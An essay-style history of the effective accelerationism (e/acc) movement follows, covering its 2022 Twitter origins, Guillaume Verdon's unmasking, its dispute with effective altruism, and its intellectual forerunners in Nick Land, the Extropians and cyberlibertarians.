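# Effective Accelerationism (e/acc): The Movement and Its Ideas

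## What effective accelerationism is and how it began

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc ("ee-ack"), is an ideology and a loose movement that began among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter (now X) in 2022. Its supporters hold that technology, especially artificial intelligence, should advance as fast as markets allow, and that attempts to slow or regulate it are the real danger. Fortune (2023) described a strong version of this view, in which pushing technology forward almost regardless of the consequences is the only ethically defensible course. Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times in December 2023 that supporters want no guardrails or gatekeepers, and that they prefer open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, to systems that big corporations control (quoted on the blog New Savanna, 2023). They call people who fear catastrophe from AI "doomers" and people who want to slow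 technology down "decels", short for decelerationists.

The founders sound milder in long interviews than the movement's memes do. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the movement's best-known account, complained in December 2023 that critics paint e/acc as reckless. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he argues that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He says customers will then avoid unreliable systems, and the market will select for safe ones more efficiently than rules that large incumbent firms help to write. This version of e/acc allows for caution but relies on buyers and courts, rather than regulators, to enforce it.

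### Effective altruism and the joke in the name

E/acc grew out of a dispute over the worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, could destroy humanity. The worry is that developers may build AGI before they know how to align it, which means making it pursue what its developers or users intend. A system far more capable than people, with goals of its own, could then destroy them. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* explains the argument that the system could do this without hating anyone, simply because humans were in the way. This kind of danger is called an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

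For years this was a niche concern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the problem in 2005, and a community of "rationalists" grew up around his blogs. In *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), the writer Nadia Asparouhova compares the support they got from wealthy entrepreneurs to a financier's support for the arts, given with goodwill but without much engagement.

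Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning, brought money and people. Toby Ord and William MacAskill started it in Oxford around 2009, building on the philosopher Peter Singer's idea that people who can prevent suffering ought to. They added that donors should count how many lives each dollar saves. Early effective altruists gave to causes like malaria nets. Later, some of them reasoned that if future generations matter as much as the present one, preventing extinction saves more lives than anything else, and they ranked AI as the top threat. Xataka describes an alliance in which rationalists identify the problem and effective altruists fund and staff the response.

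E/acc's founders combined "effective," from effective altruism (EA), with accelerationism, a family of theories that call for intensifying capitalism and technology, for ends that differ by school. They were open about mocking EA. The name applies effectiveness, a virtue effective altruists claim, to speeding up technology that many of them most want to slow. "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit," the speaker using the account Beff Jezos recalled in March 2023 in a Twitter Space, a live audio chat room, according to the transcript *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) on diyhpl.us.

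Verdon later described the contrast in machine-learning terms. He told Lex Fridman that both movements want to do good but disagree over the loss function, the quantity that an optimizer tries to make small. On his telling, effective altruists count pleasure and suffering, which he thinks leads to odd results, such as campaigns about the pain of farmed shrimp, or people who feel good scrolling TikTok forever while they produce nothing. He would instead track how much energy a civilization uses, as the Kardashev scale does in ranking civilizations, because he says energy is physical and hard to game. But many effective altruists value more than pleasure, and anyone can raise energy use by wasting energy. Verdon still differs from effective altruists in asking how large a civilization grows rather than how life goes for the beings in it.

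### Four accounts, May to July 2022

The conversations that led to e/acc began before it had a name. Asparouhova traces them to the early Covid pandemic, when Jezos and a handful of other accounts talked on Twitter Spaces about where the world was going. Many of them worked at large technology companies, found their employers timid and bureaucratic, and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. Verdon was at X, a research arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, where staff could not discuss projects even with other Google employees. He says the anonymous account let him try out thoughts he would have censored under his own name. By late 2021 he also wanted to answer what he saw as a contagious pessimism about the future, amplified by social-media algorithms. Bayeslord, the other leading voice, remembered Spaces with five or ten people, maybe twenty, at three or four in the morning.

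Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* preserves the first posts. On 31 May 2022, @creatine_cycle announced having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged @zestular, @bayeslord and @BasedBeff, the handle Jezos used then. @zestular, who went by "swarthy", replied with the name, effective accelerationism, and its short form, e/acc. On 1 June, Jezos wrote that effective accelerationism is what you get when machine-learning engineers have had enough of technocrats and authoritarians who want to be AI's gatekeepers. He also wrote, "Help unleash the beast, or get out of the way."

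Jezos also posted a grander announcement in May, which he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation. Several users responded to the new label by asking what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called e/acc's supporters "absolutely bonkers".

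Swarthy wrote the first long definition, in a newsletter on the same 31 May. He set it out as numbered theses, and the order of the argument matters:

1. Humanity's overarching goal is to preserve "the light of consciousness", a phrase he illustrated with a post by Elon Musk.
2. Technology and market forces, which he ran together as "technocapital", are growing more powerful, and nobody can stop them.
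3. As technology advances, it becomes easier to extinguish all conscious life in our corner of the universe. Trying to stall progress carries risks as well.
4. Whoever first brings about and controls advanced AI will have immense influence over the future of consciousness, and humans can still affect how this happens.
5. They should therefore try to make a "technocapital singularity" as likely as possible, and with it the flourishing of new kinds of consciousness.

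(The original has ten points; these are the ones the argument depends on.) The second step conflicts somewhat with the last, since a process that nobody can stop doesn't need help. Swarthy seems to resolve this with the fourth step, that people can still influence who steers the process even though it will happen anyway. The third step is the surprising one, because e/acc's first manifesto granted that technology could end all conscious life.

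That concession was gone by the summer. On 10 July 2022 Jezos and Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that became the movement's main reference text. The notes begin with physics, describing life as matter that has adapted to capture energy. They then move through intelligence to firms and states, and describe capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to wherever civilization can use them. Jezos and Bayeslord argue that regulators work with models too simple for a chaotic system, that a hierarchy fails if the few people at the top go wrong, and that heavy regulation reduces the variety of experiments through which a society adapts. They therefore want the free market to find the uses of new technology. They presented these ideas in opposition to what they called the "anti-AGI factions of EA", and added that e/acc has no particular allegiance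 to biology as the basis of intelligence and life. They closed by crediting swarthy's original post and inviting readers to their Twitter Spaces.

Who founded e/acc depends a little on what counts as founding. Swarthy seems to have named it and wrote the first definition, but by March 2023 he had dropped out of view. Another speaker in the Space that month said he was "lost to the wind", and Bayeslord explained that he was taking a break from Twitter. Jezos and Bayeslord kept posting and became the founders that journalists and podcasters knew. At the end of 2023, a Business Insider article that Language Log's *Effective X* quotes called the movement's exact origins unclear. That is fair about the ideas, which four people and their listeners had been discussing in late-night conversations for some time, but the first use of the name has a known date and time.

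### From a joke to a public movement, 2023

E/acc's audience stayed small for months. The 2022 posts that Know Your Meme collected include a joke design for an e/acc flag and a complaint that its supporters wanted robots to kill everyone and explore the galaxy alone, each with a little over two hundred likes. On 8 March 2023, a post by the musician Grimes that floated "aligned acceleration" as an alternative reached 763,300 views. The comparison is rough, because Grimes already had a large following and Know Your Meme picks posts that did well. But there were other signs of growing interest around the same time. The Space in which Jezos explained the name took place on 3 March, and on 11 March the two founders, still anonymous, debated AI safety on a podcast, Moment of Zen's *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023).

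The obvious cause is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Within months, an argument between subcultures had become public. Effective altruism's reputation was already damaged by then, because its star donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had run the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The technology writer Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, observes that people outside Silicon Valley began to hear of effective altruism through his rise and fall. The timing was very favorable for e/acc, which had formed to mock effective altruism.

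Later in March, e/acc gained a concrete proposal to oppose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. More than a thousand people signed initially, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field. In May, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that warned of a "risk of extinction from AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate that his company wanted to work with the government. The people building the most powerful systems were now asking for oversight. Asparouhova reports that this aroused suspicion that they were seeking regulatory capture, in which regulation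 serves the firms it should restrain.

The movement drew wider notice in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned five days later. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had links to effective altruism, and much of the press described the dispute as effective altruists against accelerationists. In Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of both camps, attributes this account to the media and some other people without endorsing it. Verdon accepted it, telling Fridman, "We almost lost OpenAI to this ideology." He concluded that a couple of directors should never be able to bring down a leading laboratory, and that many competing developers are safer than one.

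Whatever the board's reasons were, the framing helped e/acc greatly because it presented the movement as an equal of effective altruism. Effective altruism's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has committed more than 11 billion dollars by Xataka's count, while e/acc had a newsletter, some group chats and a few parties. White, too, dates e/acc's arrival in the mainstream to that crisis.

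### Forbes identifies Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Verdon, a French Canadian from Montreal who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now ran Extropic, a startup that designs computer hardware for AI. The main evidence was his voice, which reporters compared across talks he had given under his own name and Jezos's appearances on Spaces. The National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match. Verdon says the reporters also went through his private Facebook account and company filings with the US securities regulator. They contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. He then confirmed his identity because, he said, "they had me cornered". Studio Dirt reports that he described himself to Forbes as "just a gentle Canadian" and blamed the persona's intensity on what algorithms amplify.

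Forbes justified the article as a matter of public interest, which Verdon took to mean that he had just passed 50,000 followers. He objected that he had wanted people to judge his ideas without reference to his career. He also argued that anyone who challenges powerful companies needs anonymity, because companies that know a critic's name know where to apply pressure. Mike Solana's furious reply to Forbes, *Thot Police* (2023), added that Jezos had too little influence for his name to matter. Solana considered e/acc a funny meme that some famous investors liked, not a movement.

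Solana writes as an ally, but Verdon contradicts him about influence. Verdon told Fridman that many executives at AI companies "really cared what our community thought about any move they may take". If so, the public had some interest in knowing who was speaking, especially because he was campaigning against AI regulation while building an AI company that nobody could connect with the account. His worry about pressure on critics is still serious, but it would carry more weight if the account had only expressed a private citizen's opinions.

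The article made Verdon the public face of a supposedly leaderless movement. Later that month he spent nearly three hours on Fridman's podcast, where he spoke of building a "viral optimistic movement". A week later, in early January, Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) told readers to expect much more of the movement.

### An industry that had begun to doubt itself

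The founders of e/acc coined its name half a year before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT and the pause letter help to explain why people noticed the movement, but not why it existed. They also don't explain why it appealed to technologists who had nothing to do with AI. Asparouhova thinks the founders and these technologists were both reacting to self-doubt within their own industry.

She starts from the oddity that the people building AI were warning of disaster before most people had used it. In past technological revolutions, as the scholar Carlota Perez describes them, the builders were advocates, and society reckoned with the technology only after a speculative boom and a crash. Open-source programmers of the 1990s refused to restrict what people did with their code, and technologists fought the American export controls that classed cryptography as a munition. There is a precedent for the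 AI builders' warnings, though. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA.

Asparouhova traces the change of mood to the 2010s. Founders who were used to admiration faced anger over San Francisco rents and commuter buses, complaints about attention and loneliness, and, after the 2016 election, blame for Donald Trump's victory. Engineers who believed they were improving the world heard from friends and family that they were damaging it. Some took up technology ethics, some went into city politics, and others joined the New Right or the "progress" movement, which studies how to speed up innovation. With e/acc, engineers could stop apologizing. Jezos made this point on a Space in 2023, when he described colleagues at big companies sinking into self-hatred: "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes."

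On this account e/acc needs no program, and Asparouhova does not think it has one. She calls it a "cultural mirror" for people who want to build ambitious things again. That would explain why a space or biotech founder might put "e/acc" in a profile without having a view on AGI. It is also consistent with an informal Twitter poll in which supporters split about evenly between left and right.

Asparouhova is sympathetic to the movement, however. Upstream's *Bayeslord and Nadia Asparouhova on Effective Accelerationism* (2024) links to an article that she wrote with Bayeslord, and much of her evidence for the founders' motives consists of their own recollections. Less friendly observers suggest simpler motives. White sees a thin philosophical veneer over the industry's usual impulses, and Business Insider points out that many supporters are investors, founders and engineers who would profit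 from faster progress. Both explanations could be right, since wounded pride and self-interest can motivate the same person. The bigger problem for Asparouhova's explanation is that Jezos's talk of self-hatred comes from 2023, when the movement already had an audience to please. In his post of 1 June 2022, he complained about who would control AI and did not mention how engineers felt about themselves.

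## Nick Land and earlier accelerationism

In a footnote to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and Bayeslord name the English philosopher Nick Land as a forerunner. They remark that he had also emphasized the idea of capitalism as a form of intelligence in his "original founding text for accelerationism", but they do not say which text they mean. They present his work more as similar to theirs than as an influence on it. Land is an unlikely forerunner for a movement of optimists, because he had been arguing since the 1990s that capitalism would eventually dispose of the human species, and he wrote about the prospect with enthusiasm.

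### From Paris to Warwick

Land started from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. They used the word "deterritorialization" for the way capitalism dissolves fixed social orders. In a village, for example, custom may decide who works which field and who marries whom, but that order breaks down once land and labor have a price. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) restated the idea in the language of control engineering. Deterritorialization works by positive feedback, in which each change produces more of the same. Commerce pays for industry, industry gives commerce more to sell, and the cycle keeps speeding up. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback, correcting any drift to hold a room at one temperature.

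Deleuze and Guattari asked how revolutionaries should respond to capitalism. One option was for poor countries to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised. The other was to push the market further in the direction it was already going and "accelerate the process". Land finds a precedent for the second option in Karl Marx, who said in 1848 that he favored free trade because it would hasten the social revolution.

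The two French writers also thought that capitalism keeps rebuilding the states, nations and families it dissolves. When the philosopher Vincent Lê raised this reservation in *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Land answered that he had learned a lot from the two writers but that they had "absolutely zero authority" for him.

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998, where he began as an opponent of capitalism. As his editors Mackay and Brassier (2011) explain in *Fanged Noumena*, he argued that capitalism sets trade, migration and the mixing of peoples in motion but stops halfway, because it needs workers it can use and still keep at a distance. His model was apartheid, which drew black South Africans into the labor market while confining them to separate territory. He thought modern nation-states did the same to the world's poor. Finishing what capitalism had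 begun would mean dissolving nations, racism and the patriarchal family, a task he assigned to a militant and violent feminism.

By 1993, according to Lê's Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026), Land had come to think that capitalist technology would break up the human order more thoroughly than any insurrection could. In 1995 he and the "cyberfeminist" philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a collective that mixed philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, dance music and the occult. Its members included the theorist Mark Fisher and the musician Kode9. The group had an uneasy relationship with the university. By its third year, its members had left the philosophy department for an office on the main street of nearby Leamington Spa, as the music journalist Simon Reynolds (2009) reported in *Renegade Academia*. Land resigned, suffered a breakdown and later moved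 to Shanghai.

### Capital as an artificial intelligence

The best-known text of the Warwick years is Land's *Meltdown*, a short, feverish piece from the mid-1990s. It begins with the Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity", meaning a runaway process in which markets and machines improve each other faster than anyone can follow. Land dates the start of this process to the Renaissance, when new habits of calculation combined with ocean trade. In his account, social order crumbles as the process accelerates, while markets begin to manufacture intelligence and governments try to control it.

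Land holds that capitalism both produces artificial intelligence and literally is an artificial intelligence, still assembling itself. Triple Ampersand (2025) quotes him describing capitalism's history as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space" that must build itself out of its enemy's resources. The enemy is presumably humanity, which supplies the labor and the inventions.

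The argument is easier to assess without the time travel, and Lê laid out much of it in the conversation. Competition forces firms to put most of their profits into better machines and methods, because a firm that spends them on its owners' pleasures will lose to one that reinvests. Better machines bring in more profit, which pays for still better machines. Improving the machines began as a means to human ends and has become the goal itself. Nobody needs to know in advance which machine is better, since rival firms try different ones and learn from prices and profits which ones work. Land said he agreed with a huge amount of this. If a system that tests variants and uses the results to improve itself also counts as intelligent, humans start to look like parts that it will replace once it finds better ones. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," as Land puts it.

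The step from selection to intelligence is doubtful. Natural selection also tests variants and keeps what works, yet few people think evolution has a mind or a goal. Lê points to another difficulty, which comes from Ludwig von Mises, an economist he and Land both admire. Mises held that the market, however automatic it looks, always results from the decisions of individual people. If he was right, firms automate because people want cheaper goods and higher returns, and nothing would keep the circuit going once the people were gone. Land has to assume that machines could come to want things, as well as do the work.

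### Fictions that make themselves real

Land's talk of invasions from the future has a more sober counterpart in "hyperstition", a kind of fiction that the Ccru defined, among other things, as an "element of effective culture that makes itself real". In a passage reproduced in Carstens (2013), *Hyperstition*, Land says that a superstition is just a false belief, whereas a hyperstition helps to cause the thing it describes. His example is cyberspace. Novelists imagined a world inside computer networks, and the idea attracted investors, who funded something like it. In retrospect, the future can seem to have caused its own construction.

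Cyberspace is a good but modest example of hyperstition. American researchers had linked distant computers by 1969, before the word "cyberspace" existed, and Land says only that the fiction contributed to the investment. Verdon's plan for a "viral optimistic movement" relies on a similar idea, that people who expect an abundant future will be more willing to build it. But he and Bayeslord do not mention hyperstition in the *Notes*, and someone with experience in advertising could have come up with the same plan.

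### A critic's word and three factions

None of these people called themselves accelerationists in the 1990s. The cultural theorist Benjamin Noys coined the term in 2010 as a criticism. He applied it to French thinkers of the 1970s who hoped to turn capitalism against itself by making it more extreme, an attitude he summed up as "the worse the better". According to Lê, Noys did not name Land until a 2014 book. Alex Williams had already written in e-flux in 2013 that Land took this strategy to new extremes.

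Williams wanted to save part of it. In 2013 he and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto for what became known as left accelerationism, which would use the technology capitalism had developed, above all automation, to get beyond capitalism. Fisher, by then a critic of Land's politics, denied that this meant speeding everything up until the system collapsed. In a passage that the blogger Xenogothic quotes in *Effective Accelerationism*, Fisher explained that he wanted to accelerate only what capitalism sets going and then has to obstruct. Xenogothic takes this to mean the desires that capitalism creates and cannot satisfy.

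Land's position, which sides with capital, became known as right accelerationism. He thinks left accelerationism is impossible because anything able to keep accelerating society is capital "by essence". This settles by definition a question that looks factual. ARPANET, the American network of 1969, was a government project, so one could reasonably ask whether public money can drive technology as fast as private money does, but Land's definition rules that question out. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) criticizes positions that are set up so that reasons cannot count against them, and the criticism seems fair here.

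Around 2017 a younger group, mostly on Twitter, rejected both programs. These unconditional accelerationists hold that neither the left nor the right can direct the process, so nobody should claim to. They call their stance "anti-praxis". Many readers took this as advice to do nothing, but Xenogothic's *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism* rejects that reading as a confusion with Land's view. The aim is closer to a Stoic one, with a motto Xenogothic takes from Deleuze: "make yourself worthy of the process."

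### Land's turn to neoreaction

By then Land had become a leading figure in neoreaction, also known as the Dark Enlightenment, an online movement that rejects democracy and equality. The programmer Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug, had in effect founded it. He proposed running the state as a corporation with tradable shares. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* treats Land as the movement's other main figure and the more interesting of the two.

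Land told Lê that he found this attractive because libertarians understand how capitalism should work but have no power to bring it about. He argued that property rights exist only while the state permits them, and a new government can withdraw that permission, so capital would be secure only if its owners were also the sovereign. Lê's essay presents Land's whole career as a single attack on human self-importance, with capital replacing the revolutionary as the weapon. This reading fits the change of 1993 well but is less convincing for his later politics. In October 2025 Land told Monica Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, that he was a "demographic-reconstruction alarmist" who thinks mass migration threatens liberal societies, whereas when he was young he had wanted migration to help dissolve nations.

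### The white-supremacist use of the word

Security agencies usually use "accelerationism" to mean a different ideology, which researchers call militant accelerationism. Its followers commit acts of terror to set racial groups against each other, and they hope to build a white ethnostate after society collapses. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 had devoted a section of his manifesto to "accelerationism" as a tactic. In August 2024 the head of Australia's domestic intelligence agency described accelerationists as white supremacists who want society to fall so they can restore what they consider its rightful order.

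The militants' strategy existed before it was called accelerationism. Lê finds it in an American group that tried to start a race war in the 1980s and in the London nail bombings of 1999. The militants want to accelerate social conflict, while Land and e/acc want to accelerate markets and machines. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, nevertheless presents the terrorists and e/acc together as two signs that right accelerationism has outlasted the left kind. That is defensible as a remark about which politics survived, particularly since Land's neoreaction is itself far-right. But e/acc has no program of racial violence, and the word "accelerationism" in a terrorism report should not be read as a reference to Verdon's movement.

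### What e/acc took from Land

E/acc's clearest inheritance from Land is its view of capitalism. Land and the *Notes* both describe capitalism as an intelligence that no individual directs, and both predict that it will end in a "technocapital singularity", a phrase that the *Notes* use without crediting Land's *Meltdown*. But Jezos and Bayeslord derive their version from physics and biology, and they think capitalism serves the growth of civilization, whereas Land thinks it serves nothing outside itself and "grows in order to grow".

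The *Notes* may also show a fainter trace of neoreaction. In another aside, they welcome an "archipelago" of small states that would compete for members and capital until the best forms of government emerged. This looks much like the patchwork of corporate states that Yarvin imagined and Land admired, although Jezos and Bayeslord attribute the idea to the investor Balaji Srinivasan.

E/acc does not have one position on the fate of humans. Land wrote in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future" (quoted in d'Ancona, *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*). The *Notes* come fairly close to this when they disclaim any loyalty to biological life, but unlike Land, they promise that consciousness will carry on in machines. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed Land among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), but wrote there that the techno-capital machine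 "works for us", which is almost the reverse of calling mankind its temporary host. Andreessen either read Land very selectively or wanted the prestige of his name.

Land and e/acc differ most in mood. Land told Sobchak that the present acceleration "isn't progress" and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". He added that optimism and pessimism are emotional categories that do not apply. E/acc's founders find in thermodynamics a reason for life to spread. Land instead took from the French writer Georges Bataille a picture of energy pouring out of the stars toward the death of everything, as McKenzie Wark explains in Verso's *On Nick Land*. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* argues that Land is nonetheless too optimistic, because a history that heads for extinction still has a destination.

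Despite their different moods, Land and e/acc both have trouble explaining what people can change if capitalism is unstoppable. Swarthy called technocapital unstoppable in a first manifesto, then asked people to help it along. Land is more open about the difficulty. When Lê suggested that politics can change the speed of capitalism but not its destination, Land told him he had it exactly right. He compared the puzzle to Calvinism, in which God has settled everything and people must act anyway, a problem he called "notoriously unresolved". Land's account of history makes the difficulty worse. He believes that China held capitalism back for centuries, and that it broke out in northern Italy because the rival city-states there could not agree to stop it. If so, people who do agree can stop it, at least for a long time. That ought to worry Land, and it gives e/acc a better reason to campaign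 than the claim that nobody can stop technology.

So e/acc inherited from Land a theory of capital, some vocabulary and a distrust of anyone who tries to take control. The *Notes* also express some of his hostility to human self-importance, which Lê considers the point of Land's philosophy. They call it anthropocentric to insist that intelligence keep a human form, and predict that people will come to see that view as they now see geocentrism. They omit Land's refusal to promise that anything people value will survive. Supporters who never read the *Notes* probably inherited only the word "accelerationism" from him.

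### How older accelerationists received it

Xenogothic, who still identifies as an accelerationist, wrote in December 2023 that "E/acc is rubbish, of course", and described it as the market optimism of the neoliberal era relabeled for the age of AI. Xenogothic's main complaint was that e/acc had removed the wish for revolution. Left accelerationists had at least tried to distinguish their idea of progress from capitalist development, and e/acc doesn't try. Xenogothic was especially amused by Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. Tan had objected to a video that linked e/acc with the older schools, saying that he was a moderate Democrat, that e/acc was nonpartisan and that technological optimism was at its core. Xenogothic took this as confirmation that e/acc was "a centrist accelerationism".

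Noys was never on their side, and he criticizes the older movement more harshly than Xenogothic does. In his 2025 essay he says that e/acc borrows from Land and from science fiction. He notes that the novelist William Gibson meant his living, possibly thinking corporations as a nightmare, but e/acc presents them as a promise. Noys blames accelerationism itself for such results, because it answered the left's uncritical fear of technology with an equally uncritical love of it. Lê, writing in June 2026, instead sees a misunderstanding of Land, and says that the terrorists and the technologists "both have it wrong".

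Land told Lê how he chooses allies when they discussed American communists who want to speed capitalism up because they expect it to abolish work. Land thinks they are mistaken about where it leads, but he doesn't care. If they recommend acceleration, he said, "then I'm your brother". He wasn't discussing e/acc at that point, and he didn't discuss it with Sobchak, but by that standard he could accept e/acc's help while rejecting nearly everything its supporters hope for. He and e/acc also share an opponent in AI safety, which Land regards as strongly analogous to anti-capitalism, if not the same thing.

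## Extropians, cyberlibertarians and the Californian ideology

E/acc has a second set of forerunners, and it is much closer to them in temperament than to Land. In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), the British media scholars Barbrook and Cameron complained that European artists and academics were imitating the "post-human" philosophers of the West Coast's "Extropian cult". Their evidence included the program of a conference at Warwick, where Land taught. The Extropians were cheerful libertarians who hoped to live forever and had little of Land's gloom.

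### Max More's principles

The Extropians gathered in the late 1980s around a small magazine called *Extropy*, and later around an email list. Their leading thinker was Max O'Connor, an English philosopher who had moved to California and renamed himself Max More. The Observer (1995) described Extropian T-shirts, a handshake in which two people linked hands and reached for the sky, and a greeting, "Upward and Outward!" Another member went by Mark Plus. E/acc supporters follow a similar custom by adding a tag to their online names.

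The Extropians used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, a physical quantity that tends to rise in isolated systems and that people loosely equate with decay. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. More gave no way to weigh a gain in diversity against a loss of energy, so extropy cannot be measured and is really a metaphor. Verdon's measure is energy use, which engineers can quantify, but it leaves out experience and opportunity, which More had included.

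More set out five principles. "Boundless expansion" meant more intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and eventually the settlement of space. "Self-transformation" meant improving one's own mind and body through reason and experiment, and he listed drugs, meditation and, before long, direct links between brains and computers. "Dynamic optimism" meant dismissing gloom and acting as if problems had solutions, and "intelligent technology" meant using science to get past the limits of biology.

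The fifth principle, "spontaneous order", is the closest to e/acc. More argued that no group of experts can understand an entire economy, because market prices carry more information than any person or organization could collect. He saw the same order in evolution, ecosystems and brains. He told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that research on self-organizing systems was confirming his economics. His reading list for newcomers included both Ayn Rand and *Order Out of Chaos*, a book about the physics of systems far from equilibrium. He expected society to move beyond tribalism, feudalism and democracy to a network of free agents coordinated by trade.

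More also argued against the doomers of his day. He accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of hallucinating catastrophe and trying to strangle human evolution, and he proposed privatizing the air to deal with pollution. Yet in the same document he favors "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", a position some e/acc accounts would have attacked in 2023.

### The proactionary principle

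In 2004 More's Extropy Institute held a meeting to criticize the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental treaties. Roughly, the principle lets authorities restrict an activity that threatens harm before science has established cause and effect. The version that campaigners adopted at Wingspread in 1998 also requires whoever proposes the activity to show that it is safe.

More's alternative to the precautionary principle, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a technology. Under it, decision makers should count the benefits lost to a restriction, treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They should keep any restriction in proportion to the probable harm and set a date to reconsider it. More thought that a society which had always applied the precautionary principle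 would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

He was right that restrictions have victims too, and that people rarely count them. But he was unfair to his opponents when he wrote that the precautionary principle always means assuming the worst case and ignoring the harm regulation does. He had just quoted the Rio Declaration of 1992, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and specifies "cost-effective measures".

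More's own rule is also hard to apply to a danger that is speculative and permanent. It gives priority to threats that are proven, immediate and fairly certain, and to irreversible ones. Human extinction caused by AI would be irreversible, but nobody has proven it will happen, and More did not explain which consideration should take precedence. He expected people to learn by acting and to compensate for any damage afterwards, which would be impossible if humanity were extinct.

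*Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) describes the underlying disagreement as between people who would act and fix problems along the way and people who would resolve the problems first. E/acc is firmly on the first side, and Verdon's case for liability is close to More's. More preferred common law, which makes people pay for the injuries they cause, to rules that stop them in advance.

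The principle doesn't have to be libertarian. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, adapted it on his website, The Technium, and stressed that doing nothing also has hidden downsides. The sociologist Steve Fuller used it to argue for an active, "proactionary" state in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*.

### Declarations of independence for cyberspace

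While the Extropians planned for immortality, a larger group of writers, the cyberlibertarians, made a similar case about the internet. Cyberlibertarians believe that computer networks free individuals from the state, and that governments should therefore leave the networks alone. *Cyberspace and the American Dream: A Magna Carta for the Knowledge Age* (Dyson, Gilder and colleagues, 1994) divides history into three waves, in which wealth came first from land, then from mass industry and now from knowledge. It argues that mass industry needed standard products and large bureaucracies, but that a knowledge economy serves people who want different things and is too complex for any central planner. It therefore calls for massive deregulation of computing and telecommunications.

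Dyson and her co-authors were sure that the third wave would arrive whatever anyone did, and that people could fight only over the transition. Swarthy's first e/acc manifesto treats technocapital in almost the same way. But while Dyson and her co-authors expected government to shrink by half or more, they still wanted it to define property rights, enforce antitrust law and be more active than at any time since the New Deal.

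John Perry Barlow went further. A former cattle rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist, he co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. In February 1996 he was furious about a new American telecommunications law that, by his account, threatened people with a $250,000 penalty for swearing online. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, Barlow (1996) told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty over cyberspace and no way to enforce their rules, because people online have no bodies to coerce. He called cyberspace "an act of nature" and denied that anyone could build it like a public construction project.

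Barlow had declared the state irrelevant, but the US Supreme Court gave him much of what he wanted the following year when it struck down the law's indecency rules.

### Who paid for the internet

Barbrook and Cameron wanted to explain how California's hippies and businessmen, opponents in the 1960s, came to share an ideology. They pointed to programmers, designers and other skilled workers, whom they called the "virtual class". These workers were well paid and controlled their own working day, but they lived from contract to contract. They had kept the counterculture's dislike of authority but given up its politics. Hostility to government appealed to both the left, which blamed the state for funding weapons, and the right, which blamed it for interfering with markets. The belief that technology alone would bring freedom made political struggle seem unnecessary.

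"The Californian Ideology" argued that this faith depended on ignoring poverty and racism in California, and on a false history of the industry. The internet ran almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years. IBM built its first programmable digital computer because the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. Public money also paid for the state's irrigation, highways and universities, and military contracts supported its technology firms for decades. When Japanese companies threatened to take over the chip market, libertarian executives joined a government-sponsored cartel. Barlow's line about public construction projects was therefore nearly the opposite of the truth about the physical network, though it was more accurate about the communities people had built on it.

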